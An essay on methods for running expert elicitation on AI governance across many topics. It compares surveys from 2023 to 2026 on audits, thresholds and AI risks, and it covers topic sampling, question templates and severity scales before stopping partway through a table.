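# Running expert elicitation on AI governance across many topics

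## Expert elicitation and the AI governance studies done so far

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, so that other people can check, compare and combine them. Engineers and risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity for which there is no data, such as the failure rate of an unbuilt reactor. AI governance (the rules and standards for AI and the practices of the companies that build it) involves many such quantities. For example, no government has required outside audits of the most capable models for long enough to measure whether audits prevent accidents, so a legislator who wants to know has to ask experts.

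Since 2023 several research groups have run expert elicitations on AI governance, each with its own experts, questions and scale. Comparing their results requires a few terms. A topic is a governance subject with its own set of questions, such as third-party audits or compute thresholds (rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training computation). A programme is a series of elicitation exercises on different topics that follow a common design. Two answers are comparable when the difference between them reflects the topics rather than the wording, the experts or the date.

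### Polls, tournaments and reviews

An opinion poll and an expert elicitation can use the same questionnaire, but they differ in the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. A pollster draws people at random from a population to estimate what that population thinks, whereas an elicitor picks people for what they know and treats their answers as evidence about the world. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put some of the same questions to experts and members of the public in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. A pollster would treat the 10% as a finding about what Americans expect, but an elicitor would treat both numbers as estimates of the same future quantity and ask which group has better grounds for its estimate.

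AI governance studies often blur the line between estimates and attitudes. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 specialists how far they agreed with statements about what AI companies should do. They chose the specialists for their knowledge, experience and availability, so the sample was not random. Agreeing that a company should do something is closer to expressing an attitude than to estimating a quantity, and this causes much of the difficulty in combining these studies.

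In a forecasting tournament, participants predict whether events will happen by a set date, and the organisers score them on accuracy. Murphy and colleagues took most of their "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, from the top 2% of entrants in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most governance questions can't be scored this way, because no event by a set date will settle, for example, whether companies ought to commission audits. Even for questions that events could settle, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes with which to test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

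A literature review can show how often a risk or a measure comes up in published work, but it cannot place the views of authors who wrote for different purposes on one scale, and it cannot answer a question that nobody has written about. Researchers often follow a review with expert elicitation. One review sorted most of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 types. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, then asked 272 experts how likely and how severe each type was. A list made from existing sources can still omit items that experts would include. Schuett and colleagues drew their 50 statements from company practice, the literature and talks with colleagues, and their respondents proposed 50 further practices.

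Three procedures are common in this field. In a one-round survey, every expert answers the same questionnaire once, without seeing anyone else's answers. This takes each expert little time, but an expert who misreads a question cannot correct the answer in a later round.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues chose it to bring out real disagreement while removing disagreement that arises only because experts have understood a definition differently.

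Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert investigates a question and gives a private first estimate. The experts then discuss the group's estimates, and each gives a second private estimate. The coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to reach consensus.

### The main exercises since 2023

The studies fall roughly into three groups by the type of answer they collected. In the oldest group, experts rated their agreement with statements. Schuett and colleagues ran their survey in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and it is best read as a record of opinion at that time. Its 50 statements concerned practices at "AGI labs", companies whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). On average, 85.2%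 of respondents agreed with a given practice, and even the least popular one, notifying other labs before a release, scored above the midpoint of the scale. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same type of answer in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which covered only the thresholds at which a model would need further risk assessment or safeguards. Their 166 experts generally agreed that several stakeholders should set the thresholds, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

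Other groups asked experts to rate measures for effectiveness, desirability or feasibility. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) had 76 experts judge 27 measures from a literature review against four areas of risk. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) used a Policy Delphi with 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives. This variant of the Delphi method maps the range of opinion without pressing for consensus. The most recently published study of this type, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, took 24 US-based experts through three rounds on 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

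The remaining exercises collect forecasts. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked each expert to assign probabilities to five levels of severity for every risk, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports that more than 80% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected fragmented governance in 2035. Murphy and colleagues run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has put new questions to a standing panel of 339 experts in regular waves since June 2025. Most of LEAP's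 early questions concern capabilities and adoption rather than governance measures, but of all these exercises it comes closest to a programme.

| Exercise | Date | Experts | Topics | Type of answer | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, lab practices | April–May 2023 | 51 of 92 invited | 50 statements on what AGI labs should do | Agreement, five points | 1 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Published December 2024 | 76 of 303 approached | 27 mitigations, four risk areas | Ratings of effectiveness and technical feasibility | 1 |
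| Ojanen and colleagues | 2024 | 29 of 203 invited | European AI governance | Probability, desirability and importance, five points; comments | 2 |
| Schuett and colleagues, thresholds | August–October 2024; published August 2025 | 166 | 98 statements on thresholds | Level of agreement | 1 |
| Romanosky and colleagues | January–February 2025; published March 2026 | 24 | 11 categories of legal and policy measures | Desirability and feasibility | 3 |
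| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025; published June 2026 | 272 | 24 risks | Probabilities over five severity levels; ratings of vulnerability and responsibility | 3 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Published July 2026 | 350 | Frontier AI and its governance in 2035 | Predictions | 1 |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | Since June 2025 | 339 | AI capabilities, adoption and impact | Probabilities and percentiles, with written reasons | Regular waves |

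The experts column adds up to about 1,300, but that total probably counts some people more than once. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are on the public list of respondents from 2023. Both also co-authored the MIT and Queensland study, whose panel included many of its co-authors. Because most respondents answered anonymously, nobody outside the teams can work out the full overlap.

Studies with the same label also use different procedures. Saeri and colleagues let their experts see their peers' responses and revise their own. Ojanen and colleagues gave the panel only general findings from the first round, wrote mostly new questions for the second and let new people join. Only 12 experts took part in both rounds. They had good reason to do this because they wanted a wide range of views, but we cannot tell from their second round whether anyone changed their mind after seeing the others'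 answers.

The effort behind a single answer varies just as much. The median respondent in 2023 finished in 11 minutes, and the 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings in total, or about 15 seconds per statement. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons that averaged 92 words. A 15-second rating may well be right, but it is a different kind of evidence from a forecast supported by a paragraph of reasons.

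### Third-party audits

At least three of the exercises asked about third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a model or the company that made it. Their results look contradictory. In 2023, 50 of Schuett and colleagues' 51 respondents (98%) agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". In the study by Uuk and colleagues, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, making them one of the three best-supported of the 27 measures. In early 2025, RAND's panel placed mandatory audits among the least promising categories, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

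It would be easy to conclude that experts turned against audits in under two years. Perhaps some did. The trouble is that the answer in any one study is a sum of several parts:

answer = topic + wording + panel + date + procedure + chance

If two studies really cover the same topic, a difference between their answers may still reflect differences in wording, panel, date and procedure. The size of that difference alone is not enough to work out how much each of the four contributed.

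Wording alone explains much of the difference between these results. The 2023 statement was about audits that a company commissions, and it didn't specify who would require them, how the auditor would work or when the practice should start. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. Uuk and colleagues told their respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. Romanosky and colleagues asked about desirability and feasibility, which invited respondents to doubt whether Congress would pass such a law and whether a regulator could enforce it. Uuk and colleagues had told their respondents to set those doubts aside. RAND's panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely for the next five to ten years.

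One person could therefore contribute to all three results without being inconsistent. She could agree in 2023 because she thinks companies ought to hire outside auditors, agree in 2024 because she thinks well-run mandatory audits would lower the risk of an AI-assisted bioweapon, and mark mandatory audits down in 2025 because she thinks Congress will not pass such a requirement this decade.

There is some evidence on how much such differences can change an answer. Ojanen and colleagues had the same people rate the same statements for desirability and for probability, and the panel rated greater citizen participation in AI governance as desirable but less likely to happen. In the 2023 survey, third-party audits of models averaged 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2, while third-party audits of a company's governance averaged 1.3, from the same respondents on the same day. Results also depend on who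 answers. Across all 50 statements, respondents from AGI labs averaged 1.54 and academics 1.16. About half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs, so a panel with fewer of them would probably have averaged lower even if nobody's opinion had changed.

The conflict over audits most likely arose because RAND's experts doubted that audits could be imposed and run properly, more than they doubted that audits would work. A legal requirement alone does not seem to put experts off, since Uuk and colleagues' respondents assumed one and still supported audits. But this is an inference across three panels that differ in several other ways, and the results would also fit if RAND had picked a more sceptical group. Averaging 98% and 62% does not resolve the conflict, because the resulting 80% does not correspond to any question the experts were asked.

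Apparent agreement between studies needs the same caution. RAND's panel doubted that the US federal government would adopt comprehensive measures, and only 5% of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI development. Both findings are pessimistic, but one doesn't confirm the other, because a country could pass a comprehensive law and its institutions could still fall behind.

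A linking item, which is a question put in identical form to several panels or at several dates, would be a direct way to settle the matter of audits. If two panels answered the same audit question in the same month and by the same procedure, any gap between their answers would reflect only chance and differences between their members. The published studies contain no linking item on audits.

### Four meanings of scaling up

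"Scaling up" expert elicitation can mean adding experts, topics or dates, or repeating one procedure more times. Each requires different resources and solves a different problem.

Larger panels reduce the effect of chance on the results and make it possible to compare groups. If the panel were a random sample and split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points with 24 people and about 6 with 272. Comparisons between groups are less certain still, because each group is smaller than the whole panel. On whether labs should notify the government before deploying a powerful model, academics in the 2023 survey averaged 1.5 and lab staff 0.5 on a five-point scale. With only 13 academics and 25 lab staff, Schuett and colleagues could not distinguish even that one-point gap from chance. Murphy and colleagues had larger groups, so their finding of only small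 differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists carries more weight.

A larger panel measures experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with each other more precisely, but it reduces neither. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed and 51% from disagreement between experts. A larger panel also can't fix a question. Putting RAND's question about mandatory audits to 240 experts would leave any flaws in it unchanged.

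Adding topics helps with a different problem, which is telling whether a result is particular to one measure. The 98% agreement with audits is less decisive than it sounds alone, because the average practice in the same survey got 85.2%. Readers can see this only because the same people rated 49 other practices on the same scale. For the same reason, Saeri and colleagues can rank 24 risks against each other with more confidence than anyone can compare one of those risks with a result from another study. The experts' patience limits how many topics a survey can cover. A conclusion about "governance measures" in general also holds only for the list that the measures came from, and other researchers would have drawn up a different list.

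Expert opinion on AI goes out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey from one year before. Asking the same question again at later dates lets a researcher separate a change of mind from a difference between studies, but surveys in a series do not always repeat their questions. LEAP's first three waves covered different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the eighth wave, describes the first time the panel updated its answer to a question from the first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

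Using the same recruitment rule, question template, scale and number of rounds for every topic makes the results comparable. A difference between the ratings for audits and compute thresholds is then much more likely to reflect the topics themselves. Running the procedure twice on one topic with separate panels is also useful because it shows how much results change when only the people change. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether a ten-point gap between two topics is large. But a fixed procedure also repeats its faults, so a template with wording as abstract as that used in 2023 would raise agreement on every topic.

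Existing studies have mainly added experts and topics, and LEAP has begun to add survey dates. None of the eight exercises repeats another's procedure on a new topic. For a programme across many topics, this is the most serious gap, because without a shared procedure the results of each new study cannot be compared with the rest.

All four draw on the same expert hours. At LEAP's median of 44 minutes per session, 400 sessions take about 290 hours. They could cover one topic with 400 experts, ten topics with 40 experts each, five topics at two dates with 40 experts each time, or ten topics with two separate panels of 20 experts per topic. The best choice depends on what the programme is supposed to estimate.

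## Deciding what to estimate and which topics to include

Suppose three organisations can each run 400 expert sessions. A ministry wants to know what experts think of five measures in a draft bill. A charity wants to know which of 30 measures most deserve research money. A university group wants to know whether reading a short briefing changes experts' answers. These are different estimands, and the best design for any one of them would serve the other two badly.

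### Three estimands and their designs

The ministry needs to know the state of opinion on each topic, meaning the spread of answers that a defined group of experts would give to a fixed question on a given date. It can choose its topics by hand because it is only interested in measures in the bill. It could ask 80 experts about each of the five topics, and its main difficulty would be deciding who counts as an expert. Small differences in wording between topics would do little harm as long as nobody compares the topics.

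The charity does want to compare the measures, so it needs to rank all 30. The study therefore has to include every measure, and the experts have to judge them by one criterion on one scale. Even then, the gaps between scores may be too small to support a ranking. In the MIT and Queensland study, Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 for each of the top three risks, 3.47 for the fourth and 3.44 for the fifth, so the order of those five means very little.

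A ranking also depends on the criterion. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied on mean severity, but the panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%, with overlapping margins of error. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. This may be because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but could name any risk as a top concern. The charity would probably do better to sort its measures into a few broad groups than to number them from 1 to 30.

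The university group wants to estimate the average effect, over topics in general, of something such as a briefing, a discussion with colleagues or an argument against the expert's view. For a briefing, the group must choose at random which experts receive it and repeat the comparison on many topics, but no single topic needs many experts. With 40 topics and ten experts on each, five briefed and five not, the group would learn almost nothing about audits in particular, but all 400 sessions would count towards the average.

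The average effect across topics can mislead on its own. A briefing that moves answers by 5 points on every topic has the same average effect as one that moves them by 15 points on a third of topics and not at all on the rest. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, therefore suggest also reporting the standard deviation of the effects across topics, the effect on each topic, and perhaps how the effects vary with features of the topics.

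### Why a few topics cannot stand for the rest

Testing the briefing on audits alone would be simpler, but it would require assuming that the briefing works the same way on other topics. Psychologists have argued over this kind of assumption for half a century. In 1973 Herbert Clark named one version the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers compared people's reactions to a few nouns and a few verbs, used statistics that allowed for differences between people but not between words, and drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

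Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first, because it treats the six words as a fixed set. To say anything about nouns in general, the researcher has to treat the words as a sample and add the uncertainty from having drawn these words and not others.

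Leaving out that uncertainty can make false positives at least ten times as common as they should be in extreme cases, as Forster and Dickinson found when they simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues where the stimuli differed moderately in their effects, the correct analysis reduced the apparent strength of the result by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Extra participants make the estimate for those 16 stimuli more precise, so the researcher grows more confident in a result that may hold only for those stimuli. A study that asks 300 experts about two governance topics has the same weakness.

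Tal Yarkoni widened the complaint in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argues that psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. The blog post *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* recounts one of his examples, a 2014 replication of "verbal overshadowing", in which people who describe a criminal they have seen on video become worse at recognising that person later. The replication found a significant effect, but Yarkoni holds that this does not show that the effect is general, because the stimuli and testing sites should also have been treated as samples.

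Scott Clifford, Carlisle Rainey and Thomas Leeper responded to this criticism with a design they call topic sampling. The researcher lists the population of topics, draws some at random, runs the same experiment on each, and analyses the results with a hierarchical model, which jointly estimates the effect on each topic and how much the effect varies between topics. They tried it on party cues, statements of where the Republicans and Democrats stand on a policy. Earlier researchers had often tested party cues on one or two policies, such as food irradiation and farm subsidies.

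*Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024* (Rainey and Clifford, 2024) drew 48 policies from the population of those that US pollsters had asked about in 2016, such as drug imports from Canada and marijuana legalisation. Some respondents saw the parties' positions before giving their own opinion and others did not. The paper estimates that seeing the positions had an average effect of about 0.36 on a seven-point scale.

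The effect varied widely by policy. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, estimate the standard deviation between policies at 0.18, somewhat below the rough 0.25 in the talk. A similar experiment by Ben Tappin also produced 0.18. If the effects follow a bell curve, party cues had almost no effect on some policies and shifted opinion by about 0.7 points on others. The variation was partly predictable. As noted in the blog post *Does your study’s confidence interval cover the average of the effect sizes?*, effects tended to be larger on economic policies than on social ones, and smaller where people already knew the parties' positions.

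Clifford and Rainey used these figures to calculate how misleading a study of one policy can be. If a researcher draws one policy at random and tests the cue on 1,000 people, the usual 95% confidence interval accounts for the choice of people but not the choice of policy. It is therefore only about 55% as wide as it should be for a claim about policies in general, and it contains the average effect across policies 72% of the time instead of 95%. This coverage rate is 92% with 100 people and 51% with 3,000. The interval is still correct for the one policy in the study.

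Researchers often choose a topic on which they expect a large effect. If the effect on that topic is one standard deviation above average, the interval from a study of 1,000 people contains the average effect across topics only 67% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. Clifford and Rainey still see such studies as an efficient way to show that an effect exists, though they are poorly suited to estimating its usual size.

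These numbers come from members of the US public reacting to party labels, and none of the eight AI governance exercises provides comparable numbers for experts. The spread between topics could be smaller or larger for experts, so a programme would have to estimate it in a pilot. One reason to expect a sizeable spread is that a briefing can barely raise agreement that is already near 100%. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents already agreed with third-party audits, so a briefing in favour of audits could have raised agreement by at most two percentage points. Someone who tested briefings on that question alone might conclude that they do not work, even if the same style of briefing could have moved many experts on a measure that divided them.

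### Making the topic list

A designer who wants to generalise beyond the topics in the study needs a full list of the topics the findings should apply to, and the term "AI governance" doesn't define one. The designer has to write a rule specific enough that two assistants applying it separately would produce nearly the same list. For example, the rule could include every measure that appears in a bill, a technical standard or a company's published safety policy in named countries between two dates.

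Any rule for choosing topics leaves some out. The blog post on confidence intervals criticises the party-cue study for listing only the questions pollsters asked, not others they could have asked. A list drawn from bills has the same fault, since it omits measures nobody has proposed yet. I see no way to sample those, but a written rule at least lets readers see what is missing.

Lists also go out of date. Of the 48 policies from 2016, 40% appeared again in US polls three years later. Clifford and his co-authors took this as a sign of stability, but anyone running a multi-year programme on AI governance should expect to revise the list.

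The MIT AI Risk Repository, from which Saeri and colleagues took their 24 types of risk, is a ready-made list of topics. It covers risks rather than governance measures, so it suits questions about which dangers deserve attention. No panel could work through all 1,725 entries, many of which overlap. Using the 24 categories makes the survey manageable, but each category then holds up to about 70 documented risks on average, so two experts rating the same category may have different risks in mind.

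Saeri and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- **Overlap.** An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Both categories are among the five most severe, so the ranking may count part of the same danger twice.
- **Different pictures of one risk.** Experts may have imagined different chains of events leading to the same level of harm. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about which risk they were rating.
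- **Poor fit with the questions.** The severity scale had no place for harm to AI systems, so the survey told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights when they rated risks to AI welfare. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the study left this category out of its main charts.

A topic is narrow enough when two experts who read it would picture roughly the same thing. "Third-party audits" fails this test, while "a legal duty to have an outside body test each frontier model before release" comes close to passing. Topics should also be about equally specific. If "transparency" is listed with "publishing the amount of computation used in training", the broad topic will probably get more support because most people can find some version of it to like. Trying the question template on every category before finalizing the list would have exposed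 the problem with AI welfare.

The next step is to stratify the list, dividing it into groups and drawing topics from each so that a whole group isn't left out by chance. The most useful groups are those for which experts are likely to give different answers, such as binding and voluntary measures. In the party-cue study, a research assistant sorted the policies into categories, and another person might have sorted them differently. Having two people sort the list independently would show how often they disagree.

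The designer then draws topics at random within each group, ideally after publishing the list and before drafting any questions. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to swap a topic that is hard to ask about for an easier one. A ministry that wants opinions only on its own bill can skip the draw.

Most funders will insist on certain topics. These can go into a separate stratum in which every topic is included. Say a list has 200 measures, of which five are compulsory, and the programme draws 20 of the other 195. If average support is 80% for the compulsory measures and 60% for the rest, a simple average of the 25 measures included gives 64%. But the compulsory measures make up only 2.5% of the list. Weighting each group by its share of the list gives 60.5%, which is the right estimate for all 200 measures.

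### Four kinds of question

One topic can give rise to very different questions, and experts have more to offer on some than on others.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How many of the ten largest AI developers let an outside body test a model before release last year? | Company records |
| Predictive | Will a US federal law require such tests by the end of 2029? | Waiting until 2030 |
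| Causal | If the law required them, how many of every 100 serious flaws would the tests find before release? | A trial, or a comparison of similar companies with and without tests |
| Normative | Should Congress pass such a law? | Evidence together with a judgement about values |

The audit results that seemed to conflict came from questions in different rows of this table. Schuett and colleagues asked a normative question, and Uuk and colleagues asked a causal one. RAND's panel rated both desirability, which is normative, and feasibility, which is largely predictive.

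Factual questions seldom need a panel, because somebody can usually look up the answer or measure it. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the research. Experts are still useful when companies keep the relevant data secret or nobody has collected it yet. On predictive questions, they can give probabilities that others check later, but the relevant expertise may not be technical. For example, an engineer who knows how to test a model may know little about how Congress works.

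Causal questions matter most to a legislator, but they are hard to answer because nobody observes the same country both with and without a law. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and asking them for quantities they could observe directly. An auditor may have seen how many flaws a test finds, but has never seen "the reduction in catastrophic risk due to audits". It is better to ask the auditor for the number of flaws, then calculate the reduction in risk and show the steps.

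Experts can also help decide what the calculation should include. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes using them for qualitative questions, such as where to draw a system's boundaries and how to structure a model. For audits, they could advise whether to count flaws that a company fixes because it knows an auditor is coming.

On normative questions, experts can describe likely consequences and point out trade-offs that others have missed, but they have no special authority on how much delay or expense a given gain in safety is worth. Their opinions on what should happen are still worth collecting, as long as readers can tell them apart from the estimates.

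Asking in stages can keep them apart. *Critical complexity in environmental health practice* describes HENVINET, an EU project on subjects such as flame retardants and nanoparticles. Its experts assessed their confidence in the existing science, and the project then asked which policy actions that knowledge would justify. In *Health Opportunity Costs*, clinical experts answered first, and policy experts gave their judgements after considering the clinicians' answers. For audits, people who test models could estimate how many flaws a test finds, and specialists in law and regulation could then judge whether a legal duty would be worthwhile.

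### Subjects on which nobody is an expert

Morgan's more basic objection, in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, is that experts' knowledge gives them a basis for informed predictions on some topics but not on others. For example, someone may have read every AI bill since 2023 and still be no better than a careful newspaper reader at predicting which will pass. Averaging the guesses of 200 such people would produce a precise estimate, but it would still be poorly founded.

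Many AI governance outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on how legislatures, companies and rival governments react to each other while the technology changes. There are also few forecasts with known outcomes, so it is difficult to show that anyone predicts these things well.

In response, the designer can screen each topic by asking whether the experts have seen comparable cases, such as safety certification in aviation, and whether any observation could show an answer to be wrong. The experts can also help with the screening. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerned two flame retardants, experts missed having a box for "out of my expertise" or "I don't know", which they considered very different from having very low confidence in an answer. A programme could include such a box in its pilot and drop any topic on which more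 than, say, a third of the experts tick it. The threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents the designer from dropping topics because their results are inconvenient.

Screening won't catch experts who are confident and wrong, and Morgan's paper lists overconfidence among the main problems of elicitation. If 12 of 60 topics fail screening, the findings apply only to the other 48. The 12 are unlikely to be typical, since international agreements would probably fail more often than technical standards.

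The alternative is to keep a doubtful topic but report only the spread of views and the reasons for them, without averaging the views, pooling probabilities or ranking the topic. The spread is still useful because policymakers often cannot wait for conclusive evidence. A legislator who knows that experts disagree widely about a licensing scheme could, for example, pass it with an expiry date. The legislator should not get a single figure such as 40%, because it would look the same whether it came from well-founded estimates or from guesses.

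## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Each topic on the list now needs a question. If the designer drafts every question from scratch, the programme will have the same problem as the three studies of audits, whose questions were worded so differently that nobody can tell how much the experts' views differed. The designer can instead write a single sentence with gaps to fill in for each topic. Saeri and colleagues did this, changing only the name of the risk in their question, which MIT FutureTech has published with the results.

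### A template for governance measures

A question about a governance measure needs more detail than a question about a risk, because people have to adopt the measure and comply with it. The template below has six parts: an actor, a measure, an outcome, a date, a condition and an answer scale.

> Suppose that from 1 January 2028 a US federal law requires (these companies) to (do this), and that the agency in charge has enough staff to check that they comply. Imagine that without the law there would be 100 serious AI incidents in the United States in 2030. With the law, and everything else unchanged, how many would there be?

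The table fills it in for two measures that have little in common. The details are only illustrations.

| Part | Incident reporting | Compute threshold | Same for every topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Congress makes the rule; companies that offer general-purpose models obey it | Congress makes the rule; companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations obey it | Rule-maker yes, companies no |
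| Measure | Report every serious incident to the agency within 15 days | Give the agency safety test results 30 days before release | No |
| Outcome | Serious incidents, meaning at least one death or $1 million in losses | Same | Yes |
| Date | Law in force from 2028, incidents counted during 2030 | Same | Yes |
| Condition | Well-staffed agency, everything else unchanged | Same | Yes |
| Answer scale | Incidents for every 100 without the law, with low, middle and high estimates | Same | Yes |

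Because the answer is a count, 80 means the same thing for both measures. The count can also go above 100, which matters because rules sometimes backfire. For example, a company might stop looking for incidents it would have to report.

A drawback of using a shared outcome is that few experts have observed it directly. A second question can ask about something closer to their experience, such as the share of incidents that would reach the agency. The answers help explain the main estimate, but they are not comparable between topics.

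The shared outcome also suits some measures better than others. Incident reporting mainly helps regulators learn, and much of its benefit might come after 2030. If experts answer 97, they expect the law to prevent few incidents in 2030, but that doesn't show that reporting is ineffective.

An answer applies only to the version of the measure described in the question. If the question sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, an expert who favours compute thresholds but thinks this one is far too high would answer close to 100. A reader who saw only the label "compute thresholds" would think she opposed them. If the number is in dispute, the designer can list two thresholds as separate topics.

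RAND's panel doubted that Congress would pass the law. Whether it would pass needs its own question, with the same actor, measure and date.

The condition is the hardest part to write. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to imagine "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against each risk. They kept this brief because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people on a number that few could interpret. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. "Enough staff" in the template above has the same weakness.

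### Questions that assume a scenario

A condition can also describe the state of the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of LEAP, in which experts forecast several outcomes under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one.

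Comparing slow and rapid progress requires forecasts under both scenarios. The published results on authoritarianism compare the rapid scenario with an unconditional forecast, which assumes no scenario. In the unconditional forecast, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. Given rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance of four or more. This comparison understates the difference between slow and rapid progress if experts think faster progress makes backsliding more likely, because the unconditional forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress.

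Scenarios help show why experts disagree. Two experts may expect a compute threshold to have the same effect in any given scenario and still give different answers because they expect different scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about effects from disagreement about scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the US economy in each case. Economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% if progress was rapid. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon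 it would arrive. No one has made the same calculation for governance measures, where the result could be the reverse.

This format also allows a check on each expert's consistency. If the scenarios cover every possibility, an average forecast should satisfy:

overall forecast = sum of (probability of each scenario × forecast in that scenario)

Suppose an economist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and forecasts growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in those scenarios. Together, these answers imply an overall forecast of 0.8 + 1.125 + 0.6, or about 2.5%. An overall forecast of 4.5% would contradict them, because it is higher than her forecast for any scenario. Karger and colleagues wrote to experts who gave such answers, offered them a chance to revise, and left out answers that were still contradictory. For growth, they kept 64 of 69 economists but only 261 of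 401 members of the public, whom they had not contacted. The group medians hardly changed.

The growth question alone required 16 numbers from each respondent, and the whole survey took eight hours on average. A programme with dozens of topics would have time for one or two scenarios at most, and it should use the same ones throughout.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. LEAP's median expert predicted cybercrime losses of $31 billion for 2026 if progress by 2030 was rapid, and $25 billion if it was slow. Nothing that happens in 2029 can change losses in 2026, so the experts presumably treated the scenario as evidence of how fast AI was already progressing. That is sensible in a forecast, but it would distort answers to a question about a law's effect. For example, an expert might predict a high number of serious incidents in 2030 if Congress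 passes a reporting law, because Congress is most likely to act after a run of disasters. The template therefore fixes the number of incidents without the law, and experts estimate only what the law would change.

### One scale for unlike harms

Counting incidents doesn't require judging how bad each one is. Saeri and colleagues needed a way to compare severity, because their 24 risks range from privacy breaches to bioweapons. Their rubric defines five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here in shortened form.

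| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Up to 1,000 people |
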